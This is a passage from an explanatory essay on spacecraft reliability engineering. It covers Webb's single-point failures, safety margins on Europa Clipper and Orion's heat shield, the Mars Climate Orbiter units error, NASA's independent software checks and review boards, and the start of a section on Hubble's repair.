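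The independent review board listed this among the project's human errors (NASA, 2018). GAO attributes it to a design change, which seems more accurate, because a technician who followed the change perfectly would still have left the nuts unlocked. Project officials told GAO that the cover's design had prevented a realistic test of the cover alone, so the flaw appeared only when the cover was on the spacecraft. Even so, testing a few of the bolts and nuts on a small shaker might have revealed it at very little cost.

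Technicians installed new fasteners, tightened them to a set torque, glued them with epoxy and covered them, according to NASA slides by Smith (2018). The project allowed about five and a half months for the repair, which took slightly longer because technicians found tears and pinholes in the covers after removing them. The project also planned to repeat the acoustic test with the repaired hardware. Vibration tests of a subassembly had shown that part of the sunshield's structure needed bumpers to protect it during launch.

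The acoustic test was deliberately harsher than the expected launch, so the screws might have stayed in place on the real rocket. But if they had come off, they would have been loose beside folded sheets thinner than most human hairs.

### 344 parts that had to work

Kalia and colleagues count 344 single-point failures on Webb, including all 178 release devices. If each item works with probability *r*, and the failures are independent, then

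chance that all 344 work = *r*³⁴⁴

| Reliability of each item | Chance that all 344 work |
|---|---|
| 0.99 | 3 percent |
| 0.999 | 71 percent |
| 0.99985 | 95 percent |

A telescope that needed 344 parts to work would almost certainly fail if each part worked only 99 times out of 100. This calculation slightly overstates the risk for Webb, because some of the parts belong to single instruments, and losing one of those would have reduced the science without ending the mission.

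Engineers could not have demonstrated a reliability of 0.99985 by trials alone. The calculation used above for Curiosity's and Perseverance's landings also gives the number of successes in a row, *n*, needed to show it with 95 percent confidence:

0.99985ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.99985 ≈ 20,000

Each item would need 20,000 trials without a failure, or nearly seven million trials for all 344. Identical items could share trials, but the release devices alone came in six types, which would still need about 120,000 firings. The sunshield could survive only a few unfoldings.

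### What took the place of the trials

Engineers calculated the reliability of the release devices from how the devices work. They used Monte Carlo simulation to vary the current and the thickness of the fuse wire, and found a probability of about 0.9996 that the wire would melt when it should. The supplier had calculated a significantly higher figure, but Kalia and colleagues found that calculation incomplete because it used neither field nor test data.

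They also estimated the chance of a defect from each step of assembly. For a defect to reach orbit, someone has to introduce it and every later inspection has to miss it. For illustration, if a step goes wrong once in 100 times and each of two independent inspections misses one defect in ten, the risk is 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 10,000. But inspections are not always independent. Earlier in the project, an inspector accepted a technician's word that some test wiring was correct, and excess voltage then ruined pressure sensors in the propulsion system.

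The resulting reliability estimates for the six types of device were between about 0.9994 and 0.9996. If those figures applied to all 178 devices, and failures were independent, the chance that every device worked would be 90 to 93 percent. Kalia and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, so the real chance was probably higher, but this calculation shows how much risk can remain even when each device is very reliable.

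To reduce the risk further, engineers gave every motor and release device duplicate electrical circuits and designed the hinges to turn in more than one way if a bearing stuck. Heaters kept the motors warm enough to work. At the launch site, specialists checked about 600 inspection points, following a plan that required NASA staff to witness and sign off the most critical steps.

Webb's operators also had time to respond to problems, which a Mars lander's operators do not. Only the solar array had to open soon after launch, because the battery could last at most 13 hours. The operators started every later deployment from the ground and used several kinds of measurement to confirm that each had worked. If a reading passed a set limit, the software could stop a motor. The operators could then study the problem and resend the command with different settings, although this would not have repaired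 a torn sheet.

The parts may not fail independently, since a bad batch of fuse wire or an error in the assembly instructions could affect many of them. Shared causes of failure can raise the chance that every part works. If 344 parts, each with a reliability of 0.99, always worked or failed together, the chance of total success would be 99 percent, compared with 3 percent if they failed independently. But a shared cause that is absent from the tests, such as weightlessness, can make every part less reliable than it was in the tests.

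Shared causes also weaken backups. If two circuits each fail once in 100 attempts and their failures are independent, both will fail together once in 10,000. If a tenth of each circuit's failures come from a cause that disables both, they will fail together about once in 1,000.

In late 2019, a release device failed during testing at Northrop. A weakness in the design could have affected other devices, so the supplier redesigned the device and qualified the new version. The project also revised its failure analyses to include failures with a shared cause. Kalia and colleagues conclude that reliability figures are valuable for comparing early designs, but that for decisions late in a project they do not fully account for shared causes, workmanship, or interactions between hardware and software.

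### Two weeks in space

Webb's operators completed the last major deployment on 8 January 2022, two weeks after launch, with only minor problems. Before tightening the sunshield's five sheets, they paused for a day to adjust the power system and prepare the tensioning motors. Northrop engineers interviewed for *James Webb Space Telescope fully deploys, Northrop Grumman marks sunshield success* (Gebhardt and Warren, 2022) said the team used the pause to decide which temperatures the operation needed and how to point the spacecraft to reach them. The operators then tightened the sheets in two days, finishing on 4 January.

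The measurements from orbit show how well the ground tests had represented the flight. These figures come from Menzel and colleagues:

| Deployment | Measurement | Predicted | Ground test | In orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array | Time (seconds) | 37–53 | 42 | 39 |
| Telescope tower | Force (newtons) | 267–444 | 267 | 285 |
| Main mirror wings | Motor current (milliamps) | 232 and 232 | 231 and 300 | 180 and 250 |
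| Secondary mirror | Motor current (milliamps) | 300 | 460 | 190 |

The mirror motors drew less current in orbit than on the ground, presumably because they no longer had to work against gravity and the friction of the supports. The prediction for the secondary mirror was far off, but in the safe direction. The sunshield's tensioning motors drew within about 1 percent of the predicted current.

Rigby and colleagues report that 49 of the 344 single-point failures remained after the deployments. Most of these, such as having only one set of fuel tanks, are common to other science missions.

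Kalia and colleagues say their inspections and checks contributed significantly to the flawless deployment. They may well be right, but one success cannot show how much the checks contributed. Even if all 178 release devices had been identical, their success would show, with 95 percent confidence, only that each had a reliability of at least about 0.983, far below the 0.9994 that engineers had already calculated.

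## Europa Clipper and Orion: margins for conditions that cannot be reproduced

Spacecraft engineers allow for conditions they cannot reproduce on Earth by adding margin, the amount by which a design or test exceeds the worst condition expected in flight. They usually size it to cover known variation. If the model that predicted the worst condition is wrong, the margin may be far too small or no help at all. NASA ran into this problem with the transistors of Europa Clipper, a probe now on its way to Jupiter, and with the heat shield of Orion, the capsule that carries astronauts around the Moon.

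### How large the usual margins are

A strength calculation starts from the limit load, the highest load that engineers expect a structure to meet. Under NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2022), a metal structure normally has to withstand 1.4 times its limit load without breaking:

margin of safety = breaking load ÷ (1.4 × limit load) − 1

A bracket that has a limit load of 1,000 newtons and breaks at 1,540 has a margin of safety of 0.1, meaning it is 10 percent stronger than required. Technicians load a dedicated test model to 1.4 times the limit load, but they load a protoflight structure, which still has to fly, to only 1.2 times. NASA treats these factors as minimums, but a project can use lower ones if it justifies them with a risk assessment.

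NASA's standard for payload testing calls for thermal vacuum tests at least 10 °C beyond the highest and lowest temperatures predicted for the flight. If engineers predict that a radio will stay between −15 and 40 °C, technicians have to test it from −25 to 50 °C. An earlier version also required at least ten hot-and-cold cycles, but each project now chooses the number to suit its mission and temperature margin.

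For random vibration, NASA Goddard's *General Environmental Verification Standard (GEVS) for GSFC Flight Programs and Projects* (2021) sets the qualification level 3 decibels above the highest level expected in flight, and the European testing standard does the same. Decibels compare the power of two vibrations:

decibels = 10 × log₁₀(test power ÷ flight power)

Three decibels therefore means a factor of 10^0.3, or about twice the power. The rms acceleration rises by a factor of about 1.4, the square root of that increase. Suppose a unit will experience 0.05 g² per hertz in flight, spread evenly between 20 and 2,000 hertz, where *g* is the acceleration of gravity on Earth. Its rms acceleration is √(0.05 × 1,980), or about 10 g. The test doubles the power to 0.1 g² per hertz, which gives √(0.1 × 1,980), or about 14 g. If the unit responds in proportion, its solder joints bear about 40 percent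 more stress in the test than in flight.

Engineers commonly require a part to tolerate twice the radiation dose they calculate for its position behind the shielding. A transistor expected to receive 100 kilorads during the mission (the rad is a unit of absorbed radiation) must therefore tolerate 200.

### Known variation and model error

These margins work well against known variation. Rockets of the same type shake their cargo slightly differently, and sheets of the same alloy vary slightly in strength, but engineers can measure the spread and choose a margin that covers nearly all of it. For example, if a team's temperature predictions have been right on average, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 5 °C, a unit will run more than 10 °C hotter than predicted only about 2 percent of the time.

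That figure is worthless if the model itself contains a mistake, like the unconnected bracket in Webb's thermal model. The European strength factors have a similar condition. BSI's *Space engineering structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, the British edition of those rules, assumes that engineers have determined the loads and their scatter by recognised methods and can analyse the design with current ones.

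Adding 3 decibels to a vibration forecast gives little protection at frequencies where the forecast is badly wrong. NASA's launch tower for the Artemis Moon missions is an example. According to *NASA’s Readiness for the Artemis II Crewed Mission to Lunar Orbit* (2024), an audit by the agency's inspector general, engineers had focused their acoustic tests on frequencies above 150 hertz and recorded nothing below 20. For low frequencies they relied mainly on data from the space shuttle. When the first Artemis rocket lifted off in November 2022, vibrations between 6 and 8 hertz forced open the doors of electrical cabinets and let in corrosive exhaust. The launch damaged 60 cabinets, and repairs to the tower as a whole cost more than $26 million, about five times what NASA had set aside.

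A margin can absorb a model error if the error is small enough. Curiosity rotated faster than predicted but stayed far below its limit, while Schiaparelli's sensor had too little margin. But engineers can't know the size of an error they haven't found, so they have no sound way to choose a margin for it.

### Europa Clipper's transistors

Europa Clipper will orbit Jupiter and fly past its moon Europa 49 times to find out whether the ocean under the moon's ice could support life. Jupiter's magnetic field, about 20,000 times as strong as Earth's, traps charged particles and accelerates them to very high energies. *Transistors and NASA's radiation paradox*, from Australia's nuclear science organisation (ANSTO), describes two kinds of radiation damage. A single particle can switch a transistor from on to off. Radiation also traps electric charge in the transistor and creates defects, which gradually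 degrade it.

The spacecraft's electronics sit in a vault with aluminium walls about 1 centimetre thick. They include Infineon transistors that, according to NASA, were supposed to tolerate 100 to 300 kilorads. In May 2024, around when the spacecraft was travelling to Florida for an October launch, the team learned that similar parts were failing at lower doses. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Evaluating Europa Clipper’s Ability to Withstand Radiation as Launch Nears* (2024) reported that technicians had closed the vault in October 2023. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Europa Clipper Survives and Thrives in ‘Outer Space’ on Earth* (2024) describes the thermal vacuum tests the spacecraft had just been through, but those tests could not imitate years of radiation at Jupiter.

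The weakness came from a gap that the industry had not known about in its standard radiation qualification, according to eeNews Europe's *NASA tests Infineon power MOSFETs for Europa Clipper mission*. A radiation factor of two gives little protection against such a gap, because engineers calculate the factor from the part's rating. For example, a transistor rated at 200 kilorads that will receive 100 during the mission would appear to have a factor of two, but it would fail before the mission ended if its real limit were 80.

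NASA reported that by July, tests indicated some of the transistors would probably fail near Jupiter. Technicians could have opened the vault and replaced them, but this might have made the mission miss its October launch window, according to Tom's Hardware's *Transistors on NASA's Europa satellite can't handle space radiation*. There were backup windows until 2026. Engineers instead ran more tests to find out how many transistors were susceptible and how they would perform in flight. On 28 August, NASA announced that the tests were complete and that the transistors could support the planned mission, according to SpaceNews.

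The spacecraft's orbit was an important part of the argument. Europa Clipper will fly long loops around Jupiter rather than stay near Europa, where the radiation is intense, and will pass through the worst radiation about every 21 days. Greshko (2024) explains that gentle heating between flybys lets the transistors partly recover, a process called annealing. Jordan Evans, the project manager, said he had "high confidence, and the data bears it out".

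A simple invented model shows how much recovery can matter. Suppose that each flyby adds one unit of damage, and that a tenth of the accumulated damage heals before the next. After 49 flybys the damage is

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9⁴⁸ ≈ 9.9 units

Without healing it would be 49. Real transistors are more complicated because some of the damage may be permanent, and permanent damage would keep growing with every flyby.

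The transistors' specified margin was therefore not enough to protect the mission, but the orbit provided another by giving them time to recover between radiation doses. The team could count on this recovery only after measuring how these particular transistors degrade and recover. The measurements took about four months, so they could only approximate years of repeated doses and recovery.

The flight has not yet tested this conclusion, because Europa Clipper's transistors will not be exposed to Jupiter's radiation until it arrives. The spacecraft launched in October 2024 and flew past Mars in March 2025 (Gough, 2026, *Slingshot Earth*). NASA (2026) reported that it passed 3,228 kilometres above Earth in good condition on 3 December 2026. It is due to reach Jupiter in 2030 (Howell, 2026, *NASA's Europa Clipper slingshots around Earth today*).

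### Why harsher tests missed Orion's fault

Radiation also surprised NASA on Artemis I, the uncrewed flight that took Orion around the Moon in late 2022. Ground tests had led engineers to expect no unplanned power cuts, but electronic circuit breakers opened 24 times without a command. Orion's heat shield was also damaged, which was more worrying.

The shield consists of Avcoat, a resin with silica fibres and tiny glass spheres. During the return to Earth, heat turns the resin into char and releases gases, which carry heat away as they escape through the char. According to Marín's *Artemisa II* (2026), workers injected Avcoat by hand into the cells of a honeycomb for the Apollo capsules and Orion's first test flight in 2014. For Artemis I, NASA changed to 186 moulded blocks, which were easier to make and inspect but turned out to be less permeable to gas.

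After the capsule returned, engineers found more than 100 places where char had broken off in pieces instead of wearing away gradually. NASA OIG warned that such debris could make a parachute fail. Three of the four bolts that had connected the capsule to its service module had also melted and eroded more than expected. Investigators found an error in the thermal model for the bolts, and the corrected model predicted more melting than Orion's design could withstand.

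The capsule had returned by a skip entry, dipping into the upper atmosphere and rising out again before descending to the ocean. This gave NASA more choice about where it landed. NASA traced the char loss to the period between the two passes through the atmosphere. Heating decreased, so permeable char formed more slowly, but the heat already inside the Avcoat kept producing gas. The gas could not escape, and its pressure cracked the material.

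Engineers had tested the skip extensively on the ground, but at much higher heating rates than Orion experienced in flight. The stronger heating formed permeable char, which let the gas out. When technicians load a structure to 1.4 times its limit load or add 3 decibels of vibration, they assume that hardware that passes will also survive milder conditions. That assumption was false for Avcoat, and testing with a larger heating margin would have made the fault even harder to find. Fast radiation tests can mislead engineers in the same way. Amit Kshatriya, a senior NASA official, spoke of "a lot of little links in the error chain", according to The Space Review's *Artemis reentry* (2024).

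Engineers needed data from the flight to reproduce the cracking. Sensors at different depths in the shield had recorded temperatures, and technicians cut out about 200 samples of Avcoat. After improvements to an arc jet at NASA's Ames Research Center, engineers could reproduce the milder heating of the real return, and the Avcoat cracked. They ran 121 tests in all.

The most convincing evidence was that a few areas of the shield, which engineers had identified as permeable before the flight, did not crack or lose char. Engineers then tested a block with permeable and non-permeable sections in the arc jet, which helped confirm that trapped gas caused the damage. Comparing pieces of nearly the same material under the same heating gives much better evidence than adjusting a model to fit the damage afterwards.

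The heat shield's margin saved the capsule in 2022. Enough of the shield remained to keep the cabin at about 24 °C, and NASA concluded that a crew would have been safe. But extra Avcoat could not have protected the parachutes from debris. NASA also could not use it to predict how much char the next shield would lose, because that required understanding why the first one had cracked.

### A new path for the same heat shield

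Technicians had already installed a similar shield on the Artemis II capsule, which was to carry a crew. In December 2024 NASA decided to keep the shield and change the return path. Marín describes the new path as a gentler version of the skip, with two less pronounced heating peaks. It would shorten the shield's exposure to high temperatures from 20 minutes to 13, although the capsule still had to lose the same total energy. The inspector general had warned that a different path could make the char loss worse or cause new kinds of failure.

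Charles Camarda, a former shuttle astronaut and NASA research scientist, was one of the most prominent critics of this plan. *Is Orion's heat shield really safe* (Berger, 2026) reported that NASA's new administrator, Jared Isaacman, invited Camarda and another former astronaut, Danny Olivas, to discuss the shield with the agency's engineers in January 2026. The meeting did not change Camarda's mind. In *Artemis II Heatshield Concerns* (Camarda, 2026), he argued that "you cannot say you have margin if you do not understand the failure mechanism".

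NASA thought it understood the mechanism, so the dispute was partly about what counts as understanding. According to Camarda, engineers had calibrated their crack-prediction tool on samples 10 to 15 centimetres wide, while the shield is 5 metres wide. He wrote that the tool could estimate whether a crack would start but not whether it would grow until a piece broke off. Avcoat's permeability also varied by a factor of at least 1,000 within a single block, which made the gas pressure very hard to calculate.

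Camarda also objected to NASA's use of Monte Carlo simulation. A crack lets gas through, which changes the pressure, and the pressure affects how the crack grows. If the model leaves out this feedback, extra runs cannot reveal it, as with Schiaparelli's parachute. Camarda wrote that engineers had seen pieces of Avcoat break off in an arc-jet test in 2019 but had dismissed the result. If so, they repeated Perkin-Elmer's mistake of dismissing readings that showed a flaw in Hubble's mirror.

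His most specific objection was that about 40 to 45 percent of the medium and large pieces had come off during the first dip, before gas could build up in the skip, so he expected the new path to do little good. He added that the shield on Artemis II was even less permeable than the one on Artemis I.

NASA also had an argument that did not depend on predicting cracks. Its engineers studied what would happen if large chunks of the shield came off completely and exposed the composite structure underneath, according to Jatan.space's *Moon Monday #257*. At the January meeting, they presented a test in which they had held a torch to this structure. The approach was sensible because a capsule that can survive the loss of a chunk is safer whatever causes the loss, though Camarda called it a sign of desperation. But a torch poorly reproduces the flow around a returning capsule, so the test could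 not show conclusively that the capsule would survive.

Another critic told Scientific American that the risk of a heat-shield failure was between one in five and one in 50. He noted that NASA had neither changed the material nor tested it again on an uncrewed flight.

### What Artemis II showed

Artemis II entered the atmosphere at about 11 kilometres per second on 10 April 2026 and returned its four astronauts safely. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *How did Artemis II's heat shield perform*, NASA soon reported that the char loss was much smaller than on Artemis I and consistent with the later arc-jet tests. In October, NASA (2026) confirmed that the shield had performed as expected. NASA counted nine damaged areas, compared with 103 on Artemis I, according to Marín. Engineers also found none of the earlier wear around the separation bolts.

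The safe return is weak evidence about how risky the flight was, since even a mission with a one-in-five risk of failure succeeds 80 percent of the time.

The number of damaged areas is much more informative. If the new path had prevented only the losses after the first dip, and Camarda's percentages applied to all the damage, roughly 40 areas would have remained. A less permeable shield should have had even more. There were nine, which is strong evidence that NASA had identified the main cause and that Camarda was wrong about the new path.

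His criticism of the calculations holds up better. Engineers can know that a change will reduce cracking and still be unable to calculate where pieces will break off or how large they will be. One successful flight does not give them that ability, and a different return path would need its own evidence.

For capsules returning from later landing missions, NASA is making more permeable Avcoat blocks, which should let the gas escape on a wider range of reentry paths. Because the material is different, Artemis II is only partial evidence that the new shields will work. Their qualification tests need to cover mild as well as severe heating, since the old blocks cracked under mild heating.

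## Independent checking and review boards in NASA missions

NASA has outsiders check its projects in two main ways. Analysts based in West Virginia examine the software of its most important missions, and a panel of experts called a standing review board follows each large project from its first requirements to launch. Both find real problems, although there is little evidence of how many. Both can also miss errors in parts of the project they aren't asked to examine.

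### Checking software from outside the project

In independent verification and validation (IV&V), an organisation separate from the developer checks a system, mostly its software. NASA traces its IV&V programme, which began in 1993, to recommendations by the National Research Council and the presidential commission on the 1986 Challenger accident. More than 275 people work at the programme's base in Fairmont, according to NASA's *Katherine Johnson IV&V Facility*.

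The analysts are separate from the developer in management, funding and technical judgement. They choose which software to examine and report outside the project's chain of command. The project does not control their budget, so it cannot cut their funding over an unwelcome finding. The analysts use their own methods instead of repeating the developer's checks.

A simple calculation shows why separate methods matter. Suppose that developers find 50 errors in a program, outside analysts find 40, and 20 errors are on both lists. The analysts caught 20 of the developers' 50, or 40 percent. If the two groups searched independently, the analysts probably caught about 40 percent of all the errors, so

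total errors ≈ 50 × 40 ÷ 20 = 100

Together the developers and analysts have found 70 errors, which leaves about 30. But if the analysts share the developers' assumptions, they will tend to find the same errors. With 32 errors on both lists, the formula gives a total of about 63, of which the two groups have found 58. The estimate then leaves only about 5 errors to find, but if the true total is still 100, there are 42.

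NASA sorts its projects into three categories by cost, priority, and whether they carry people or much radioactive material. Its software rules require independent verification and validation (IV&V) for all projects in the top category and for the middle-category projects whose failure NASA is least willing to risk. Managers can also require it for other projects. Within a mission, analysts rank the software's functions by how likely an error is and how much harm it would do, then spend most of their time on the highest-ranked functions.

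Independent checkers look for gaps and contradictions in the requirements, trace each requirement through the code to a test, and run some of the software on simulated spacecraft. They ask whether the software does what it should, whether it does anything it shouldn't, and how it responds when something goes wrong. They ask the second question to find faults like the one in Mars Polar Lander's touchdown software.

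The benefit of independent checking is hard to measure, because an error that someone corrects before launch causes no accident, and the developers might have found it later anyway.

### How Mars Climate Orbiter was lost

Mars Climate Orbiter was a weather satellite that NASA launched in December 1998 and lost on arrival at Mars in September 1999. Lockheed Martin Astronautics built the spacecraft and ran it from Denver, while JPL navigated it from California. NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) traces the loss to ground software that used the wrong units.

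Sunlight pushed on the spacecraft's single solar panel and tended to turn the spacecraft. Flywheels absorbed this effect by spinning faster. To slow them down again, the spacecraft fired small thrusters, which also changed its course slightly. The ground program calculated the impulse of each firing (force multiplied by time) and wrote it to a file for the navigators. The specification called for newton-seconds, but the program supplied pound-seconds:

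1 pound-second ≈ 4.45 newton-seconds

A firing of 4.45 newton-seconds therefore appeared in the file as 1, and the navigators counted less than a quarter of its effect. At the orbiter's launch mass of 629 kilograms, the missing 3.45 newton-seconds would change its speed by 5.5 millimetres per second. Over 100 days, ignoring gravity and later corrections, that would add up to about 47 kilometres.

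The thrusters also fired 10 to 14 times more often than the navigators expected. Engineers had planned to flip the spacecraft over every day so that the effects of sunlight would cancel out. They later dropped this plan without telling the navigators.

The spacecraft's own computer did the same calculation correctly, in metric units. But the ground program apparently never went through an end-to-end test, and the board wrote that it was "not clear" whether anyone had done IV&V on it. Hubble's builders had made a similar mistake with the instrument that guided the polishing. In both cases, a tool on the ground that could ruin the mission got less scrutiny than the hardware and software that flew.

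The navigators had plenty of warning. Formatting errors made the files unusable for the first four months, so they estimated the effect of each thruster firing from emails giving its time. Within about a week of starting to use the corrected files in April 1999, they saw that something was wrong with the figures. But they could directly measure only the spacecraft's motion towards or away from Earth, and most of the thrust was sideways. The spacecraft also sent its own figures to Earth, but the navigators did not learn this until long after launch.

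They tried to resolve the conflict by email instead of using the project's formal system for reporting anomalies. Navigators also calculated the path in three ways. The one that used only Doppler data (measurements of speed along the line to Earth) consistently put the spacecraft closer to Mars than the other two did, and nobody resolved that disagreement either.

| Time of estimate | Closest approach to Mars (kilometres) |
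|---|---|
| Target of the last course correction, 15 September | 226 |
| The following week | 150–170 |
| About an hour before arrival | as low as 110 |
| Reconstruction after the loss | 57 |

Engineers thought the spacecraft could survive at altitudes as low as 80 kilometres. The team discussed an emergency manoeuvre shortly before arrival, but had not prepared the analysis, tests or procedures for one. On 23 September the spacecraft passed behind Mars 49 seconds earlier than predicted, and the team never regained contact.

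Four days later the navigators consulted the spacecraft engineers about the discrepancies, and by 29 September they had found the error. They could probably have discussed the discrepancies in April. NASA concluded, in JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, that the real problem was the failure of its systems engineering and its "checks and balances", since such mistakes are bound to happen.

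The navigators who flew the mission had joined shortly before launch and had not attended the main design reviews. Their organisation was running three Mars missions at once, and the orbiter had one dedicated navigator, supported by the team leader. The board wanted other navigation experts to check the team's work. This seems right, because a specialist who saw that the three calculations disagreed would have had good reason to ask why.

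The board also examined Mars Polar Lander, which was due to land about six weeks later. After five days of meetings at JPL and a review in Denver, the board warned that the lander's fuel might freeze in its pipes and that cold engines might fire unevenly. It did not find the touchdown fault, a missing line of code, that probably destroyed the lander. Experienced outsiders can quickly recognise dangers they know from other projects, but they have little chance of finding a coding error like this in a week of briefings.

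### Standing review boards

After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA replaced a series of separate review teams with a single board for each programme or project. Two people who worked on the 2007 rule that made this change explained in a NASA article (2013) that they wanted reviews to be collaborative rather than adversarial. A project can therefore suggest board members whose expertise it respects, but cannot approve or reject them.

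*NASA's Standing Review Board Practices* (NASA Office of Inspector General, 2025) reports that a typical board has 12 to 16 people from outside the project, including engineers and specialists in safety, cost and scheduling. They review the project at six points: when it has set its requirements, defined the mission, finished the preliminary design, finished the detailed design, begun to assemble the system, and prepared for operations. The preliminary design review matters most for the budget because it supports the cost and launch date that NASA then commits to.

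The board should get access to cost and schedule data 100 days before a review, with formal deliveries 60 and 20 days before it. Each member writes an individual assessment and can file a request for action, which the project must answer. The chair summarises the findings within two days, and the board later briefs senior managers.

The board only advises. NASA's associate administrator, or the head of the directorate responsible for the project, decides whether the project may continue.

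When a project is in trouble, NASA can also appoint an independent review board to investigate particular concerns for a limited time. NASA's *Independent Life Cycle Review Process FAQs* (2007) explain that these special reviews can combine members of the standing board with outside experts. Members of a newly appointed board are not defending advice they gave earlier, but by the time they start, the project has usually spent much of its money.

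### Webb's 2018 review

In March 2018, after an assessment by the Webb telescope's standing review board, NASA planned to launch in about May 2020. NASA then appointed an independent review board led by Tom Young, a retired aerospace executive. In June, NASA moved the launch to 30 March 2021 and put the telescope's total cost, including operations, at $9.66 billion. Part of the extra delay came from loose fasteners that technicians found in April.

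Young blamed a 29-month delay on human errors, "embedded problems", inexperience with things like the sunshield, excessive optimism, and the system's complexity, according to Spaceflight Now's *Webb's launch delayed to 2021 at an extra cost*. The human errors included cleaning propulsion valves with the wrong solvent. Gizmodo's *NASA Delays James Webb Space Telescope Yet Again* defines embedded problems as those that inspections and tests had missed. The board warned that two problems discovered later than they should have been "raise the possibility of other such issues", Aerospace America reported.

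Young (2018) told Congress in *Testimony to the Committee on Science, Space and Technology* that maximising the chance of success required following all 32 of the board's recommendations. According to Smith, the recommendations for Northrop Grumman dealt with matters such as assembly and testing mistakes, staffing, morale and embedded problems. Those for NASA covered matters including transport, the launch vehicle and the risks of preparing the telescope for use in space.

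The board estimated that the whole delay would cost $1 billion. The Los Angeles Times' *If NASA can overcome human error and other problems, its James Webb* (2018) reported that the latest delay would add about $837 million and bring the development cost to $8.8 billion. Young thought NASA had a "very high probability" of meeting the new date if it rigorously followed the recommendations. Webb launched nearly nine months after that date, partly because of the COVID-19 pandemic.

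NASA's *James Webb Space Telescope Independent Review Board Assessment Report* (2019) describes how the board reconvened to check whether NASA and Northrop had acted on its advice. Its members interviewed staff and analysed the cost and schedule again. NASA later added a note to its original announcement (NASA, 2018) saying that the review had "enhanced the likelihood of mission success". In late 2019, more than a year after the board had warned about hidden problems, a release device failed in testing, which provided some evidence for the board's judgement.

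### What the boards catch and miss

In the inspector general's survey, 100 of 137 respondents thought standing boards had identified significant issues that projects had overlooked or underestimated, and 122 of 138 knew of no case in which a board had failed to report a significant issue that later proved costly. The second figure is weak evidence, because many respondents had served on the boards and might never have learned what their boards had missed.

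The auditors also looked at particular projects, including OSAM-1, a planned NASA spacecraft for refuelling satellites. In February 2022, the project's standing board called the schedule aggressive but concluded that the project met all the criteria for its detailed design review. Two months later, NASA raised the cost from $1.8 billion to $2.1 billion and postponed the launch to December 2026. An independent board later recommended ending the project, and NASA approved this in February 2024.

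On Psyche, a mission to a metal-rich asteroid, the standing board correctly identified the schedule as the largest risk. The guidance software and its testing were still late, and the spacecraft launched 14 months later than planned. Psyche's independent review board wanted NASA to track technical requests until the standing board was satisfied with the answers. One survey respondent said that projects closed requests about problems they believed were under control, and that those problems later became expensive.

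The boards seem to have recognised the schedule risk in both cases, but this did not prevent the delays. Both cases were mainly failures of cost and schedule, so they provide little evidence of how often a board prevents a spacecraft from failing in flight.

### Criticisms and NASA's replies

A review board can assess only the information it receives. Hubble's outside reviewers never had the full set of readings from the test instruments, and the problem persists in a milder form. In the 2024 survey, 59 of 125 respondents said that missing or late information had harmed a review. The auditors examined the records of 72 reviews and could not tell whether the data had arrived on time for 53 of them, because the documents were missing or inadequate.

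Five of 23 review chairs said that someone at NASA had pressed them to change scores or recommendations, most often by softening the language or adjusting the scoring. Twelve of 109 other members reported similar pressure. Even one softened warning can matter a great deal if it concerns the fault that later ends the mission.

Reviews can also become routine. Two of NASA's five mission directorates (the divisions that run its programmes) had outdated guidance for their review boards, and 56 of 90 board members said the training was insufficient. Most respondents wanted more contact with projects between the formal reviews. That would help boards notice problems earlier, but some worried it would burden the projects and make reviewers less independent.

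The auditors' most serious criticism was that NASA's directorates control their own review boards. In 2015, NASA closed the central office that ran the reviews and gave the job to the directorates, which could then "grade their own homework". A small office created in 2022 supports the process but cannot enforce the rules. The auditors wanted NASA to strengthen its oversight role.

NASA agreed with the aim but not that remedy, saying the office already gave board members an independent way to raise concerns. It promised a revised handbook by March 2026 and training for new members by July 2026. These changes are useful, but they leave the directorates in charge of reviewing their own projects.

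### Budget cuts and reorganisation in 2025 and 2026

The White House's 2026 budget request would have cut IV&V funding from $43.3 million in 2024 to $13.8 million, according to The Dominion Post's *NASA IV&V in Fairmont faces drastic funding cut* (2025). Even the 2024 funding was only about 0.17 percent of NASA's $24.9 billion budget that year (NASA, *FY 2026 Budget Technical Supplement*, 2025). Saving money is therefore a weak argument for a cut this deep, given how expensive one lost spacecraft can be.

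The request would also have reduced the share of IV&V's funding that came from a central account for safety and mission services, from about 91 percent in 2024 to 72 percent. The rest came from accounts that pay for missions, so the change would have made the analysts more dependent on the parts of NASA whose software they check. When The Dominion Post asked about the effects, NASA replied that the money would "help sustain IV&V's missions at lower cost" but did not explain which work would stop (*NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility*).

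Congress rejected most of the proposed cuts to NASA and gave the agency $24.438 billion for 2026, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Great News for NASA in the House-Senate FY2026 Appropriations Report*. That total does not determine how much goes to Fairmont. House Science Committee Democrats (2026) accused NASA of carrying out the White House budget request in 2025 without waiting for Congress, though NASA's leaders had repeatedly denied doing so.

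NOTUS's *Staffing Cuts Are Threatening NASA's Plan to Land on the Moon* reported that NASA lost more than 4,000 civil servants in 2025 and that the White House has proposed cutting its budget by 23 percent in 2027. The departures could make review boards harder to staff, because NASA prefers civil servants as members. Even before the departures, more than a quarter of survey respondents said their regular jobs left them too little time for board work.

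In 2026 NASA announced that it would merge four directorates into two and leave the science directorate unchanged, according to The Center Square. Administrator Jared Isaacman promised that there would be no closures or programme cancellations. But officials at the two directorates with outdated review guidance had told the auditors that they had not updated it mainly because of earlier reorganisations, so this one could easily cause further delay.

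## Repairs after launch: Hubble, Huygens, Viking 1 and Voyager 1

Engineers have repaired several spacecraft after launch, including some with faults that every test and review had missed. They have sent astronauts, changed a flight path and rewritten software from billions of kilometres away. But a repair can make things worse. In 1982, engineers lost contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars because of an update meant to preserve its batteries.

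### Hubble's new optics

Opticians had polished Hubble's main mirror very accurately to the wrong shape because their test instrument was faulty. The error therefore followed a smooth curve that a single number, the conic constant, could describe. If engineers knew that number accurately, they could make small mirrors with the opposite error to cancel it.

Engineers had two main ways to find the error in the shape of Hubble's mirror. They could work backwards from the blurred images of stars, or measure the preserved test equipment and calculate the shape it must have produced. Burrows (1991) reported in *Hubble Space Telescope optics* that the two methods gave the same result. Either method alone could have been misleading, because poor alignment can also blur an image and the equipment might have shifted in the years since the polishing.

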